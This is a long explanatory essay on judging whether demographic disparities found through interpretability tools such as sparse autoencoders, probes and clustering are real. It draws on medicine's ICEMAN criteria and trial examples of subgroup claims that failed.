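# When a Subgroup Disparity Found by Interpretability Tools Is Real

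## What it means to find a disparity inside a model

*Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025) describes a feature inside a language model that responds to mentions of Black patients in hospital notes. The feature also responds to "cocaine" and "incarceration".

Findings like this come from a fairly new kind of audit. Older audits compare a model's outputs for different groups, for instance how often it misses a disease in women and in men. Auditors now also examine *model internals*, the numbers a model computes between input and output, and some conclude from them that a model treats or serves a group differently. They are looking for a *subgroup disparity*, a difference between a group and everyone else in how a model performs or in what it outputs. A feature that responds both to Black patients and to cocaine, found by searching some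 16,000 features, is a lead rather than a disparity, because nobody has yet compared any predictions.

Medical researchers have long dealt with leads of this kind. Some searched many patient subgroups for one in which a drug worked better, and published effects that later trials failed to replicate. In response, researchers developed criteria for judging such claims, including ICEMAN, a rating instrument from 2020. Whether those criteria apply to AI audits depends on what the auditor has found.

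### From numbers to groups of people

A neural network turns its input, such as a chest X-ray or a hospital note, into a long list of numbers and passes it through layers, each of which computes a new list from the last. These numbers are called *activations*. An *embedding* is the list that represents a whole image or text, often several hundred numbers from a late layer, and similar inputs tend to have similar embeddings. The numbers aren't labeled "age" or "race", so an auditor needs a tool to relate them to groups of people.

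The simplest tool is a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read an attribute from a model's activations without changing the model. Researchers usually score it by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random member of the group above a random non-member. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, trained probes on CheXzero, a chest X-ray model, and identified Black patients with an AUROC of 0.78. Three radiologists looking at the same images did barely better than guessing. Because a probe needs labelled examples, it can only find groups that the auditor already had in mind.

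A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second network that rewrites an activation vector **x** as a much longer vector **z** in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds **x** from it. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give one common form of the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ‖**z**‖₁

Here **x̂** is the rebuilt vector. The left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction, the right-hand term penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Each entry of **z** is a *latent*, with an activation strength for every input. To name a latent, someone reads the texts that activate it most strongly, or has a language model describe them, so the name is an interpretation. The name suggests a group when those texts concern the same sort of person.

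An auditor can also find groups by using an algorithm to sort embeddings into *clusters* of nearby points, then checking who is in each cluster. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) obtained 15 clusters of chest X-rays this way. The clusters followed the angle of the image and the presence of tubes or other devices more than they followed sex or race, and some matched nothing in the records. Groups that come from latents or clusters are *data-driven partitions*, meaning that someone chose them by looking at the data or the model, whereas an ordinary audit fixes its groups beforehand.

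### Why auditors search internals at all

If an auditor knows which group to worry about and has the labels, comparing outputs directly is easier and usually better. Peng and colleagues, who favour SAEs, concede that simple baselines have beaten SAEs in large evaluations on tasks where the concept is known in advance. They argue that SAEs are useful for concepts nobody thought to specify.

The labels often do not exist. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review of medical AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, in which fewer than 4% came with information on race or ethnicity and fewer than 19% with information on age groups. Laws and privacy rules can also make labels hard to get. The usual workaround is a proxy, such as a sex label predicted by another classifier, but *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) warns that a weak proxy can make bias look larger or smaller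 than it is.

Even good labels may miss the groups that matter. Bissoto and colleagues used an unusually well-annotated dataset to study a model that detects an enlarged heart. The model's accuracy was 0.88 for men and 0.87 for women, and it ranged from 0.80 to 0.94 across all the labelled groups they tried. Across the 15 clusters their method found, it ranged from 0.61 to 0.92. Finding this wider range is the method's appeal, but it is hard to tell how much of the extra spread comes from the model, because a method that chooses its own groups has more ways to find a wide spread.

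### Three claims that reports run together

An auditor who writes that a model "contains racial bias" could mean that the model represents race, that it uses race, or that its outputs or errors differ by race. People often assume that each of these leads to the next. Yang and colleagues, for instance, found that CheXzero missed disease more often in Black, female and younger patients. They also used probes to show that the model encodes demographics, and suggested that this encoding might explain the gaps. It might, but neither measurement tests whether it does.

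The easiest claim to support is that a model *represents* a group attribute. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) defines this as being able to decode group membership from the model's internals above chance, and adds that the result depends on the dataset as well as the model. The evidence should therefore include a probe that predicts group membership above chance for people it has not seen, and a description of those people. The probe may be detecting something other than the attribute itself. In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers to tell Black from White patients using nursing notes, and the best reached 0.83. Part of the signal came from diagnoses that are more common in Black patients, such as sickle cell anaemia, asthma and diabetes.

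To show that the model *uses* the attribute, researchers have to change the model's internals and watch the output. *Ablation* removes a feature, for example by setting a latent to zero. *Steering* strengthens it. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) does this by replacing the model's internal state **h** with **h** + α**d**, where **d** is the feature's direction and α is the steering strength. *Activation patching* copies activations from one input into the processing of another. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) had a language model invent patients with multiple sclerosis, and 94% of them were women. When they copied in activations from the sentence "The patient is Male" at a single layer, at double strength or more, every invented patient was a man. Race was more spread out inside the model, and patching had less effect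 on it.

Steering can overstate how much a model uses an attribute. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave a language model 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that were identical except for a typically Black or typically White name. They computed the average difference between the model's internal states for the two kinds of name and added it to the internal states for 32 White-name applications that the model had approved. In the middle layers this turned almost every approval into a denial, while differences between names of the same race had far less effect. But the effect required adding about forty times the average difference, much more than a name produces by itself. Without steering, the model's decisions showed no visible gap, with approval rates of 27.27% for White-name and 27.13% for Black-name applications. Ablation is more direct evidence of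 everyday use because it measures how much of the ordinary output depends on the feature.

Showing that *outputs or errors differ* means computing the same measure for the group and for everyone else. This requires a group label for each person and, for errors, the correct answer, but no access to the model's internals.

In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) used about 230,000 X-rays to measure how well a probe could predict patient attributes from a model's embeddings, how much a disease classifier used those attributes, and how much its performance differed between groups. To measure use, they subtracted from each embedding whatever a linear regression could predict from the attribute, retrained the classifier on the remainder, and recorded the loss in AUROC. The probe scored 0.942 for sex, but removing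 sex lowered the classifier's AUROC by less than 0.001. For race (Black or White), the probe scored 0.83, and removal lowered AUROC by 0.0015. Heart failure was harder to predict, at 0.774, but removing it lowered AUROC by 0.018. The AUROC gap between race groups averaged 0.069, many times the loss from removing race.

The contrast is striking, but chance alone would push the 0.069 gap above zero, because it is the score of the best-served of four race groups minus that of the worst-served, calculated separately for each model and finding. Averaged over findings, the four groups' scores were close, between 0.752 and 0.767. Subtracting the linear trace of race also doesn't fully test whether a classifier uses race, because a retrained classifier can compensate using other parts of the embedding, and a nonlinear probe could still read race at 0.91 after the subtraction. Kim and colleagues show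 only that a classifier of this simple kind hardly needs the linear trace of race. They found the same pattern in CheXzero, but Yang and colleagues had CheXzero diagnose from text prompts, without a retrained classifier, so the explanation Yang and colleagues suggested is still possible.

The three sometimes occur together. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) erased the linear traces of sex, race and age from the embeddings of another X-ray model, BiomedCLIP. For patients under 40, the excess rate at which the classifier misclassified sick people as healthy fell from 0.167 to 0.054, so the encoded information probably contributed to that gap. The gap between Black and White patients also shrank, from 0.095 to 0.044, but that change was too uncertain to count as a finding.

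### What "real" means

A disparity can be unreal in more than one way, and a test that rules out one way may be useless against another. A real disparity, as the word is used from here on, meets three conditions:

1. Chance did not produce it.
2. The way the auditor drew the groups did not produce it.
3. The model causes it, rather than something that travels with the group.

Every audit looks at a limited number of people, so a disparity can arise by chance. Even a model with exactly the same error rate for everyone will usually make somewhat more mistakes on one group than on another in a given sample. A *p-value* is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference. In the mortgage study, only 22 of the 1,500 pairs got different decisions. The model approved only the White name in 12 of them and only the Black name in 10. If race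 made no difference, each of those 22 would be a coin toss, and 22 tosses split 12 to 10 or more unevenly 83% of the time, so p = 0.83. A split of 17 to 5 would have given a p-value of about 0.017, below the customary threshold of 0.05.

Askari and Golnari point out that a small p-value is not the probability that the finding is due to chance, and that a large one does not prove there is no difference. With so few pairs, the test could easily miss a modest preference.

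The threshold of 0.05 also assumes a single test. When no real disparity exists, about one test in twenty still gives a false alarm, so an auditor who checks 20 unrelated groups has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Someone who tests each of 16,000 latents should expect about 800. This is *multiplicity*, the rise in chance findings as an analyst examines more groups, outcomes or cut points, and model internals contain a very large number of all three.

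Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, shows how impressive the best of many flukes can look. He compared the way a language model arranges demographic groups internally with the way those groups answer real surveys, and did so at 1,024 small components of the model. Then he shuffled the group labels, so that any match was pure luck, and kept the best of the 1,024 correlations each time. Depending on the type of group, one shuffle in twenty gave a best correlation above a value between 0.34 and 0.46. Had someone reported one of those components alone, without mentioning the other 1,023, it would have passed for a solid result. (His actual best correlations were higher than the shuffled ones for all six types of group.)

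A gap between groups can be statistically significant and still be created by the way the groups were drawn. Bissoto and colleagues used a clustering method that takes the model's own predictions as an input, and one of their clusters consists largely of X-rays that the model had scored as showing an enlarged heart. In that cluster the model caught 98% of true cases but correctly cleared only 2% of the people without the condition. Sorting any classifier's cases by score will produce a top group like this, because nearly everyone in it has been called positive. The difference is far too large to be chance, and it would recur in new patients because they would be sorted the same way. Bissoto and colleagues did in fact form their clusters on one set of images and measure them on another.

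A gap can pass both of these checks and still come from something correlated with group membership. X-rays taken from front to back make the heart look larger than those taken from back to front, so a model may make more errors on a group with more front-to-back images, even if it would treat identical images the same way regardless of group. Bissoto and colleagues note that differences between the sexes in X-ray audits often come from support devices such as tubes and lines. In Kim and colleagues' data, the share of images that show a given finding differed between race groups by as much as 0.20, and subtracting race from the embeddings moved the average race gap only from 0.071 to 0.070. Such a gap affects patients the same way whatever its source, but an auditor who blames the model's representation of race will probably try to fix the wrong thing.

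## How medicine judges claimed subgroup effects

A randomised trial assigns patients by chance to a treatment or a control, and its main result is an average over all its patients. Schandelmaier (2019), in *Evaluating the Credibility of Effect Modification Claims in Randomized Controlled Trials*, points out that nobody matches this average. If a trial includes men and women, and 30% of them have diabetes, the result averages over both sexes and over people with and without diabetes. A doctor who uses it to treat a diabetic man assumes that neither the patient's sex nor his diabetes changes the drug's effect.

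Sometimes that assumption is wrong. *Effect modification* (also called a subgroup effect or an interaction) means that a treatment's effect differs by a patient characteristic. To show it, investigators compare treated with untreated patients within each group, then compare the results between groups. An AI audit usually needs only one comparison, between a group's error rate and everyone else's. But the search for such differences is much the same and can mislead in the same ways.

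### Aspirin and the trouble with searching

The ISIS-2 trial found that aspirin substantially reduced vascular deaths in patients with a suspected heart attack. When its investigators split the patients by star sign, aspirin appeared to do slight harm to those born under Gemini or Libra and a lot of good to everyone else. Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues (2020) call this analysis provocative in their manual, *Instrument for the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses (ICEMAN)*, and it has become a standard warning. Twelve signs make 66 possible pairs, so the worst-looking pair will probably look bad whatever aspirin's true effect.

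Such a result does more harm when the characteristic sounds medical. The first large trial of aspirin after a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply, found that the drug prevented strokes in men but not in women. For years, many doctors therefore withheld aspirin from women with disease of the brain's blood vessels. Later studies and pooled analyses did not find this difference. According to the manual, the investigators may have planned to compare the sexes, but they had not predicted which would benefit more and had no biological reason to expect a difference.

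Another example involving aspirin comes from carotid surgery, which clears a narrowed artery in the neck to prevent strokes. Investigators tested more than 20 patient characteristics without correcting for the number of tests, and found that surgery helped less in patients who took only low-dose aspirin. In a later trial, researchers randomly assigned surgical patients to low or high doses, and the low-dose group did better. The manual attributes the first result to chance, which is plausible after so many uncorrected tests. Another possible explanation is that the first trial's investigators did not assign aspirin doses, so patients on low doses may have differed from the others in ways that made surgery riskier.

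### From lists of criteria to ICEMAN

Methodologists began publishing criteria for judging these claims in the early 1990s. Yusuf, Wittes and Probstfield wrote about the analysis of subgroups in randomised trials in 1991, and Oxman and Guyatt followed in 1992 with *A consumer's guide to subgroup analyses*. By 2009 a set of seven questions was widely used, and Sun, Briel and colleagues extended it to eleven that year in *Subgroup Analysis of Trials Is Rarely Easy (SATIRE)*.

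The seven older questions were these:

- Does the comparison come from within one study, rather than from setting one study against another?
- Does an interaction test make chance an unlikely explanation?
- Did the investigators state the hypothesis in advance?
- Was it one of only a few?
- Is the effect large?
- Does it recur across studies?
- Does indirect evidence, such as biology, support it?

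Sun and colleagues added four more criteria. They asked whether the characteristic was already present when the trial assigned treatments, whether the investigators had correctly predicted the effect's direction, whether the effect was independent of other subgroup effects, and whether it also appeared in closely related outcomes.

Schandelmaier used the eleven questions in a review of an ultrasound device for healing broken bones. Trials at high risk of bias showed a clear benefit, while trials at lower risk showed essentially none. The questions helped him convince the journal's editors and a guideline panel, which then recommended strongly against the device. But he found them awkward to use because some overlapped, others did not apply, none came with a fixed set of answers, and there was no way to combine the answers into an overall judgment.

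He and his colleagues therefore surveyed 150 publications and found 36 different criteria in 30 sets. *Development of the Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses* (2020), the companion paper to the manual, describes how a group of 15, including nine outside experts, reduced the criteria to five questions for a single trial and eight for a *meta-analysis*, which pools several trials. Seventeen review authors, trial investigators and journal editors then tried drafts on published claims.

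Before answering ICEMAN's five questions, a user has to specify the one characteristic, one outcome and one measure of effect that the claim concerns. The measure matters because subgroups can differ on one scale and not on another. A treatment that halves everyone's risk has the same relative effect on all patients, but it lowers a 4% risk by 2 percentage points and a 40% risk by 20.

The user must also check that the characteristic predates the treatment. An intensive-care trial compared strict with conventional control of blood sugar. Strict control seemed to raise mortality among patients who stayed less than three days and lower it among those who stayed longer. But strict control itself shortened stays, so patients on conventional treatment needed a better outlook to leave within three days, and the short-stay patients in the two arms were no longer comparable. The treatment had helped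 determine the groups, much as the model's own predictions helped determine the cluster of X-rays that Bissoto and colleagues formed.

### The five questions

Each question has four possible answers, running from those that lower the credibility of a claim to those that raise it.

| Question | Definitely lowers | Probably lowers, or unclear | Probably raises | Definitely raises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
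| Did the investigators correctly predict the direction? | Clearly an afterthought, opposite to the prediction, or biologically very implausible | Vague hypothesis or no clear direction | Firm statement of a correct prediction, but no protocol to confirm it | Correct prediction in an earlier protocol |
| Does earlier evidence support the effect? | It points the other way | Little, weak or unclear support | Limited or indirect support | Strong support, such as a significant interaction in a related trial |
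| What is the interaction p-value? | Above 0.05 | Above 0.01 and up to 0.05, or no test available | Above 0.005 and up to 0.01 | 0.005 or less |
| How many effect modifiers did they test? | More than 10 without correction, or an openly exploratory analysis | 4 to 10 without correction, or an unknown number | 3 or fewer, but no protocol | 3 or fewer according to a protocol, or a correction for the number |
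| If the characteristic is continuous, did they avoid arbitrary cut points? | They chose the cut point that fitted the data | Cut point of unclear origin | Cut point fixed in advance | No cut point, full range of values |

The question about direction requires a specific prediction. Investigators who write in their protocol that "the effect may vary by age" will be right whether the drug works better in the young or in the old. The manual rates such a statement as probably not much better than having no hypothesis. In a trial comparing vasopressin with norepinephrine for septic shock, the investigators expected vasopressin to have its advantage in the sicker patients. The advantage appeared in the less sick patients instead, with a *risk ratio* (the risk of death on vasopressin divided by the risk on norepinephrine) of 0.74, against 1.04 in the sicker patients. Someone could no doubt have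 thought of a reason for that result too, which is why the manual gives little credit to explanations found afterwards.

Earlier evidence can count against a claim as well as for it. In a trial of the breast cancer drug neratinib, women whose tumours had hormone receptors seemed to benefit much more than women whose tumours lacked them. The investigators themselves cited five related trials, of which two had found similar benefits in both groups and three had suggested the opposite pattern.

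An *interaction test* checks whether the effects in two groups differ by more than chance would explain. Investigators often test each group separately instead and announce that the drug works in men and not in women. If a trial has 3,000 men and 500 women, the same benefit may be statistically significant in the men but not in the women simply because there are fewer women. According to the manual, such a pattern provides no information on whether chance explains the difference.

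The tests are hard to count because investigators can vary outcomes, time points and statistical methods as well as patient characteristics. Sun and colleagues mention a review that found one cardiovascular study with 23 subgroup variables and 17 outcomes. Testing every variable against every outcome would take 391 tests, and about 20 would produce p-values below 0.05 by chance alone. The manual recommends relying on a dated protocol rather than a paper's own account of what was planned, citing research that such accounts are sometimes inaccurate.

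Searching for a cut point is another way of running many tests while reporting one. Investigators studying the breast cancer drug everolimus divided patients at the 75th percentile of a chromosomal instability score. They disclosed that they had searched for the cut point that gave the largest difference between the groups. Even so, the interaction p-value was 0.17, above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

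### From answers to a rating

The user marks the overall rating on a continuous line and is meant to base its position on the weak answers. One answer in the worst column usually caps the rating at moderate, however good the other four are, as do two answers in the second-worst column. Two answers in the worst column usually cap it at low. A claim with all its answers in the two worst columns rates very low, and one with no answers there very likely rates high. The developers describe these rules as suggestions and leave some combinations, such as a single answer in the second-worst column, to the user's judgement.

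| Rating | Rough confidence that the effect is real | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | Under 25% | Use the overall result for every group |
| Low | 25 to 50% | Use the overall result, but note the uncertainty |
| Moderate | 50 to 75% | Use separate results for each group, but note the uncertainty |
| High | Over 75% | Use separate results for each group |

The manual's worked example is tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding. In the CRASH-2 trial of injured patients, the drug reduced deaths from bleeding when doctors gave it within an hour of injury (risk ratio 0.68) or between one and three hours after it (0.79). When they gave it later than that, it seemed to increase those deaths (1.44). The p-value for the interaction between treatment and time was below 0.0001. The investigators had chosen the three time periods in advance, and an analysis that treated time as continuous gave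 a consistent result.

The claim gets only a moderate credibility rating on ICEMAN. No earlier trial or cohort study had shown a similar effect, so the evidence question gets a second-column answer. The number of tests gets a worst-column answer, because the investigators had planned their four subgroup analyses for other outcomes and labelled this one exploratory. That answer seems harsh, since multiplying the p-value by four would still leave it below 0.0004 and, according to the manual itself, multiplicity is unlikely to affect the conclusion. But a second-column answer would still have limited the rating to moderate, because it would have been the claim's second such answer.

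### How claims have fared

Most published subgroup claims are weaker than the one for tranexamic acid. *Credibility of claims of subgroup effects in randomised controlled trials* (Sun and colleagues, 2012) examined 207 trials that reported subgroup analyses, 64 of which claimed a subgroup effect on their main outcome. The investigators had clearly stated the hypothesis in advance in 26 of the 64, but had correctly predicted the direction of the effect in only 4. They had obtained a significant result from an interaction test in only 6.

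In *Evaluation of evidence of statistical support and corroboration of subgroup claims*, Wallach and colleagues (2017) collected 117 subgroup claims from the abstracts of 64 trials and found a significant interaction behind 46 of them, or 39%. That rate is much higher than 6 in 64, probably in part because they calculated interaction p-values from the published numbers instead of relying on investigators to have run the test. Of the 46 findings, 13 came from prespecified analyses and one had a correction for multiple testing. Later trials or meta-analyses had retested only five of the 46, and none of the retests found a significant subgroup effect.

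The survey shows that subgroup claims are rarely retested, and that a significant interaction in one trial is not much of a guarantee that the effect is real. But five failed retests are too few to show that subgroup claims are nearly always false. If one claim in three were true and retests always detected the true ones, all five would still fail about 13% of the time. Retests can also miss real effects.

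Reviews that pool trials have similar problems. Paquette, Alotaibi and colleagues (2019), in *A meta-epidemiological study of subgroup analyses in cochrane systematic reviews*, looked at 17 reviews of treatments for atrial fibrillation, a disorder of heart rhythm. Of the 17 planned subgroup analyses that the reviewers carried out, 6 showed an effect, compared with 8 of the 10 unplanned ones. This is probably because reviewers ran or reported unplanned analyses after noticing a possible effect, rather than because unplanned guesses are better than planned ones.

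In cancer research, *Differential Treatment Effects of Subgroup Analyses in Phase 3 Oncology Trials* (2024) applied ICEMAN to large late-stage trials and rated most subgroup claims low or very low. Fewer than 1% of the trials controlled the rate of false alarms across their subgroup analyses. Subgroup claims can decide who gets a drug. In *How to report and discuss subgroup analyses in clinical practice guidelines?*, Ninomiya, Miura and colleagues (2025) describe a trial of the lung cancer drug durvalumab. The drug improved survival in patients whose tumours carried the protein PD-L1 but seemed not to in those whose tumours had almost none, and the European Medicines Agency approved it only for patients with PD-L1. The agency had requested this analysis, which was not planned, and because the trial had not required a PD-L1 test, the comparison within the low-PD-L1 group was unbalanced.

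### Chelation in diabetes

Few subgroup claims have looked as strong as one from the Trial to Assess Chelation Therapy (TACT), or been retested as directly. TACT gave 1,708 heart attack survivors 40 infusions of either a placebo or a solution containing EDTA, a chemical that helps the body get rid of lead and other metals. The aim was to prevent deaths, strokes, further heart attacks and certain hospital treatments. Across all participants, the *hazard ratio*, which compares the rates of events in two groups, was 0.82. A value below 1 favours EDTA.

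Nearly all of the benefit was in people with diabetes. *The effect of an EDTA-based chelation regimen on patients with diabetes mellitus* (2014) reports that 25% of the 322 diabetic patients on EDTA had an event, against 38% of the 311 on placebo. The hazard ratio was 0.59, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) from 0.44 to 0.79. The 1,075 patients without diabetes showed no reduction in events. Diabetes was a prespecified subgroup, the interaction p-value was 0.004, and the benefit in diabetic patients remained statistically significant after correction for the number of subgroups.

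ICEMAN did not yet exist, but the claim would have done fairly well on it. The p-value and, given the correction, the number of tests both fall in the best column. Diabetes is a yes-or-no characteristic, so the question about cut points does not apply. The likely weak spots are earlier evidence and the prediction of direction, since a subgroup can be named in advance without predicting how its effect will differ. With second-column answers on both, the rating could still have reached moderate, high enough that ICEMAN's guidance is to use separate results for diabetic patients. The 2014 paper was more cautious, calling for replication and stating that the findings did not justify routine chelation for diabetic patients after a heart attack.

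The replication, TACT2, enrolled only people with diabetes and a previous heart attack. According to *Multivitamins After Myocardial Infarction in Patients With Diabetes* (Ujueta, Lamas and colleagues, 2025), its designers calculated that 282 events would give them an 85% chance of detecting a hazard ratio of 0.70, a smaller benefit than TACT had found. The trial recorded 342 events. *Edetate Disodium-Based Chelation for Patients With a Previous Myocardial Infarction and Diabetes* (Lamas, Anstrom and colleagues, 2024) reports events in 35.6% of the 483 people who received EDTA and 35.7% of the 476 who received placebo, with a hazard ratio of 0.93 (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.16). These data are compatible with a small benefit, but not with one as large as TACT's.

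The infusions did work chemically, as the median level of lead in the blood fell from 9.03 to 3.46 micrograms per litre. One possible defence of the original finding is that the patients had changed, and better treatment overall may have left less for chelation to do. The American College of Cardiology's *Trial to Assess Chelation Therapy 2* (2024) notes that more people in TACT2 took statins and drugs against clotting, and that some took newer diabetes drugs that protect the heart and were not available during TACT. But only about 22% of participants in TACT2 were taking the newer drugs when they enrolled, so those drugs alone seem unlikely to have eliminated a 41% reduction.

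A single failure doesn't discredit the checklist either, because between a quarter and half of claims with a moderate rating should turn out false. But TACT2 does show that a claim can have a subgroup named in advance, a correction and a p-value of 0.004, and the benefit can still fail to appear in new patients.

### Weak points of the checklist

ICEMAN's developers concede that its thresholds are arbitrary, such as the one that makes testing three modifiers help a claim and testing four hurt it. Their experts disagreed about whether to have thresholds at all, and the p-value cut-offs of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.005 were a compromise. The developers defend using several cut-offs as a way to show that credibility comes in degrees, and they give the p-value no more weight than any other answer. None of the 17 people who tested ICEMAN objected to the thresholds, and some liked having them spelled out.

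A more serious difficulty is that interaction tests often miss real differences. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, part of the current guideline for reporting trials, says that their power, or chance of detecting a real difference, is typically low. The ICEMAN manual gives this as a reason not to set the p-value thresholds lower. The scheme that Ninomiya and colleagues devised for Japanese lung cancer guidelines goes further and accepts an interaction p-value of up to 0.15 as plausible, provided that the trial succeeded overall and the characteristic predates the treatment. A claim with a p-value of 0.14 can therefore earn that scheme's top credibility rating, even though ICEMAN would treat chance as a very likely explanation.

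Which rule is better depends on the harm a mistake would do. The looser rule suits a panel that fears overlooking a group the drug fails, and the stricter one suits a panel that fears withholding a good drug from a group, as physicians did with women. The developers built ICEMAN to judge claims that a difference exists, and they say claims of no difference would need other criteria.

When the developers published ICEMAN in 2020, they had not tested whether two people rating the same claim would agree, but said they planned to. Whether the ratings are right is even harder to establish. Someone could check how many claims in each band hold up in later trials, but so few investigators attempt replication that the developers doubt there will ever be enough data. Until someone does this, "50 to 75%" is the considered opinion of a group of experts rather than a measured success rate.

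The developers warn that the five questions may not cover everything that matters when an algorithm has searched the data for subgroups. The scale for the number of tests, for instance, stops at "more than 10", so testing 11 patient characteristics would get the same answer as testing 16,000 latents.

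## How internal features are turned into subgroups, and the false gaps this creates

A reviewer using ICEMAN names one patient characteristic, such as diabetes. An auditor who starts from model internals has only activation strengths or embeddings, and must use them to sort people into groups before comparing anything. Several methods can do this, and each can produce a gap between groups even when the model treats everyone alike.

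### From activations to groups

The simplest way to turn a feature into a subgroup is to set a threshold on one latent. The latent has a separate activation for each word or word fragment in a hospital note, so the auditor reduces these to one number per patient, often the highest, and puts every patient above the threshold in the group. If the latent is the one that responds both to Black patients and to "cocaine", the group will include patients of any race whose notes mention cocaine. It will also include more patients with long notes, because a longer note has more chances to exceed the threshold, and sicker patients tend to have longer notes. Comparing note lengths inside and outside the group would reveal this length bias.

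Clustering uses the whole embedding. In *k-means*, one of the simplest methods, the auditor chooses a number of clusters, k, and the algorithm places k centres among the points. It assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. K-means produces k clusters even if the data don't contain k groups. *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance* (2026) gives an example with two true groups, where k-means with k set to three split one group in two.

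An auditor can also search for groups in which one input matters unusually much to the model. Chang, Fishman and Neel (2024), in *Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations*, do this with a measure they call *feature importance disparity*. Its average form is

|average importance of the feature in the group − average importance over everyone|

One search algorithm defines groups by combinations of protected attributes such as race, sex and age, and it searches far more combinations than anyone could check one at a time. In COMPAS, a dataset on whether criminal defendants reoffended, the number of earlier offences mattered much more for a group made up largely of Native American and African American men, about 9% of the training data. The model's accuracy for this group was only about 1% lower than for everyone, and its false positive rate was about 1% higher. The same search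 would work on latents if the auditor replaced each input's importance with a latent's contribution to the output.

Importance can differ between groups even when the model applies one rule to everyone. SHAP, one of the importance measures in the study, divides a prediction into contributions from each input. In a simple additive model, an input's contribution is w × (x − x̄), where w is its weight, x the person's value and x̄ the average value. Suppose each earlier offence adds 0.1 to a risk score, and people in one group have two more offences than average. The disparity is then 0.2, although the model counts every offence the same way. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that such correlations can cause part of a disparity, and offer their method as an aid to investigation rather than proof of bias. An auditor could rule this out by comparing members and non-members of the group with similar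 records.

A ratio of importance can also be misleading when its denominator is close to zero. In a census dataset, Chang and colleagues found a group for which age was 225 times as important as for the whole population, but age's average importance for the population was almost zero.

### How DOMINO forms clusters

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) introduced a clustering method for finding *slices*, groups of cases that share a characteristic and on which a model does badly. Papers on newer methods, such as *CB-SLICE* (2026), still compare against it. Domino first turns each image into an embedding, using a model such as CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned images to place images and phrases in the same space. It then clusters the images and names each cluster with a phrase whose embedding is similar to the cluster's.

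The clustering step uses a *mixture model*. This assumes that every case comes from one of several clusters, and that each cluster has its own typical embedding, its own mix of correct labels and its own mix of predictions from the model under audit. The algorithm adjusts the clusters to make the following quantity as large as possible:

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) · P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ

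Here P(Sⱼ) is the share of cases in cluster j, and zᵢ, yᵢ and ŷᵢ are the embedding, correct label and prediction for case i. The exponent γ sets how much labels and predictions count relative to the embedding. When γ is zero, DOMINO clusters cases by their embeddings alone. Eyuboglu and colleagues set γ to 10.

An exponent of 10 gives the model's predictions a lot of weight. Suppose the model predicts "positive" for 90% of the cases in one cluster and 10% of those in another. A positive prediction then multiplies the odds in favour of the first cluster by 9 if γ is 1, and by 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, if γ is 10. An embedding of 128 numbers can still outweigh this, which is why DOMINO needs such a large exponent. When Eyuboglu and colleagues added the model's error to the embedding as one more number, the other numbers outweighed it.

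DOMINO also begins with clusters in which almost every case has the same type of result, such as a false positive. After fitting 25 clusters, it reports those in which predictions and correct labels differ most. This suits an engineer who wants a coherent set of mistakes to fix, but it is a poor way to estimate how badly a model performs on a group, because the algorithm picks the group partly for its mistakes. One baseline in the study ignored the images and sorted cases into true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. On natural images, it beat DOMINO at recovering one type of slice, but a group containing only false positives has zero accuracy regardless of the model.

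Eyuboglu and colleagues tested DOMINO on 1,235 pairs of a dataset and a model, each with a known weak slice, and it found the slice in 36% of them. *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, by Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, describes one such model, trained to detect neckties using photos in which ties and glasses usually appeared together. The model correctly classified 99.1% of people without a tie, but only 51.9% of people without a tie who wore glasses, and DOMINO found that slice. Tests like these measure how often DOMINO misses a weak slice, but they cannot measure how often it reports one that isn't there, because every test contained a real one.

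### The chest X-ray study

Bissoto and colleagues made the fullest published attempt to use DOMINO as an audit tool. They divided 223,228 chest X-rays into 178,684 for training, 22,263 for validation and 22,281 for testing, and trained a model to detect an enlarged heart. The model's *sensitivity* (the share of people with the condition whom it flags) was 0.47, and its *specificity* (the share of people without the condition whom it clears) was 0.94.

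One study removed the correct labels from DOMINO's formula but kept the model's predictions, so that a hospital could use the method on patients without a confirmed diagnosis. The embeddings came from CLIP, so the only input from the audited model was its predictions. The study fitted 15 clusters on the validation images and then assigned the test images to them.

Accuracy and sensitivity varied more across the clusters than across groups labelled by recorded attributes. Sensitivity ranged from 0.10 to 0.98 across the clusters and from 0.39 to 0.60 across the labelled groups. After correction for the number of comparisons, 11 of the 15 clusters and 8 of the 17 labelled groups differed significantly in accuracy from all other images. Accuracy across the clusters ranged from 0.61 to 0.92, a spread of about 30 percentage points. Chance is not a plausible explanation, because fifteen random groups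 of equal size would typically span about 3 points.

To check that the method can find real causes, Bissoto and colleagues planted two marks, bright vertical lines and a hospital tag, in a copy of the dataset. Each mark appeared on 80% of the images with an enlarged heart and 20% of the others, so a model could learn to use it as a shortcut. They then tested on images where the marks were unrelated to the disease. The clusters separated all four combinations of marks, and the differences in accuracy between them reflected the true gaps. An auditor who knew only about the lines would have missed the larger gaps that the tag caused.

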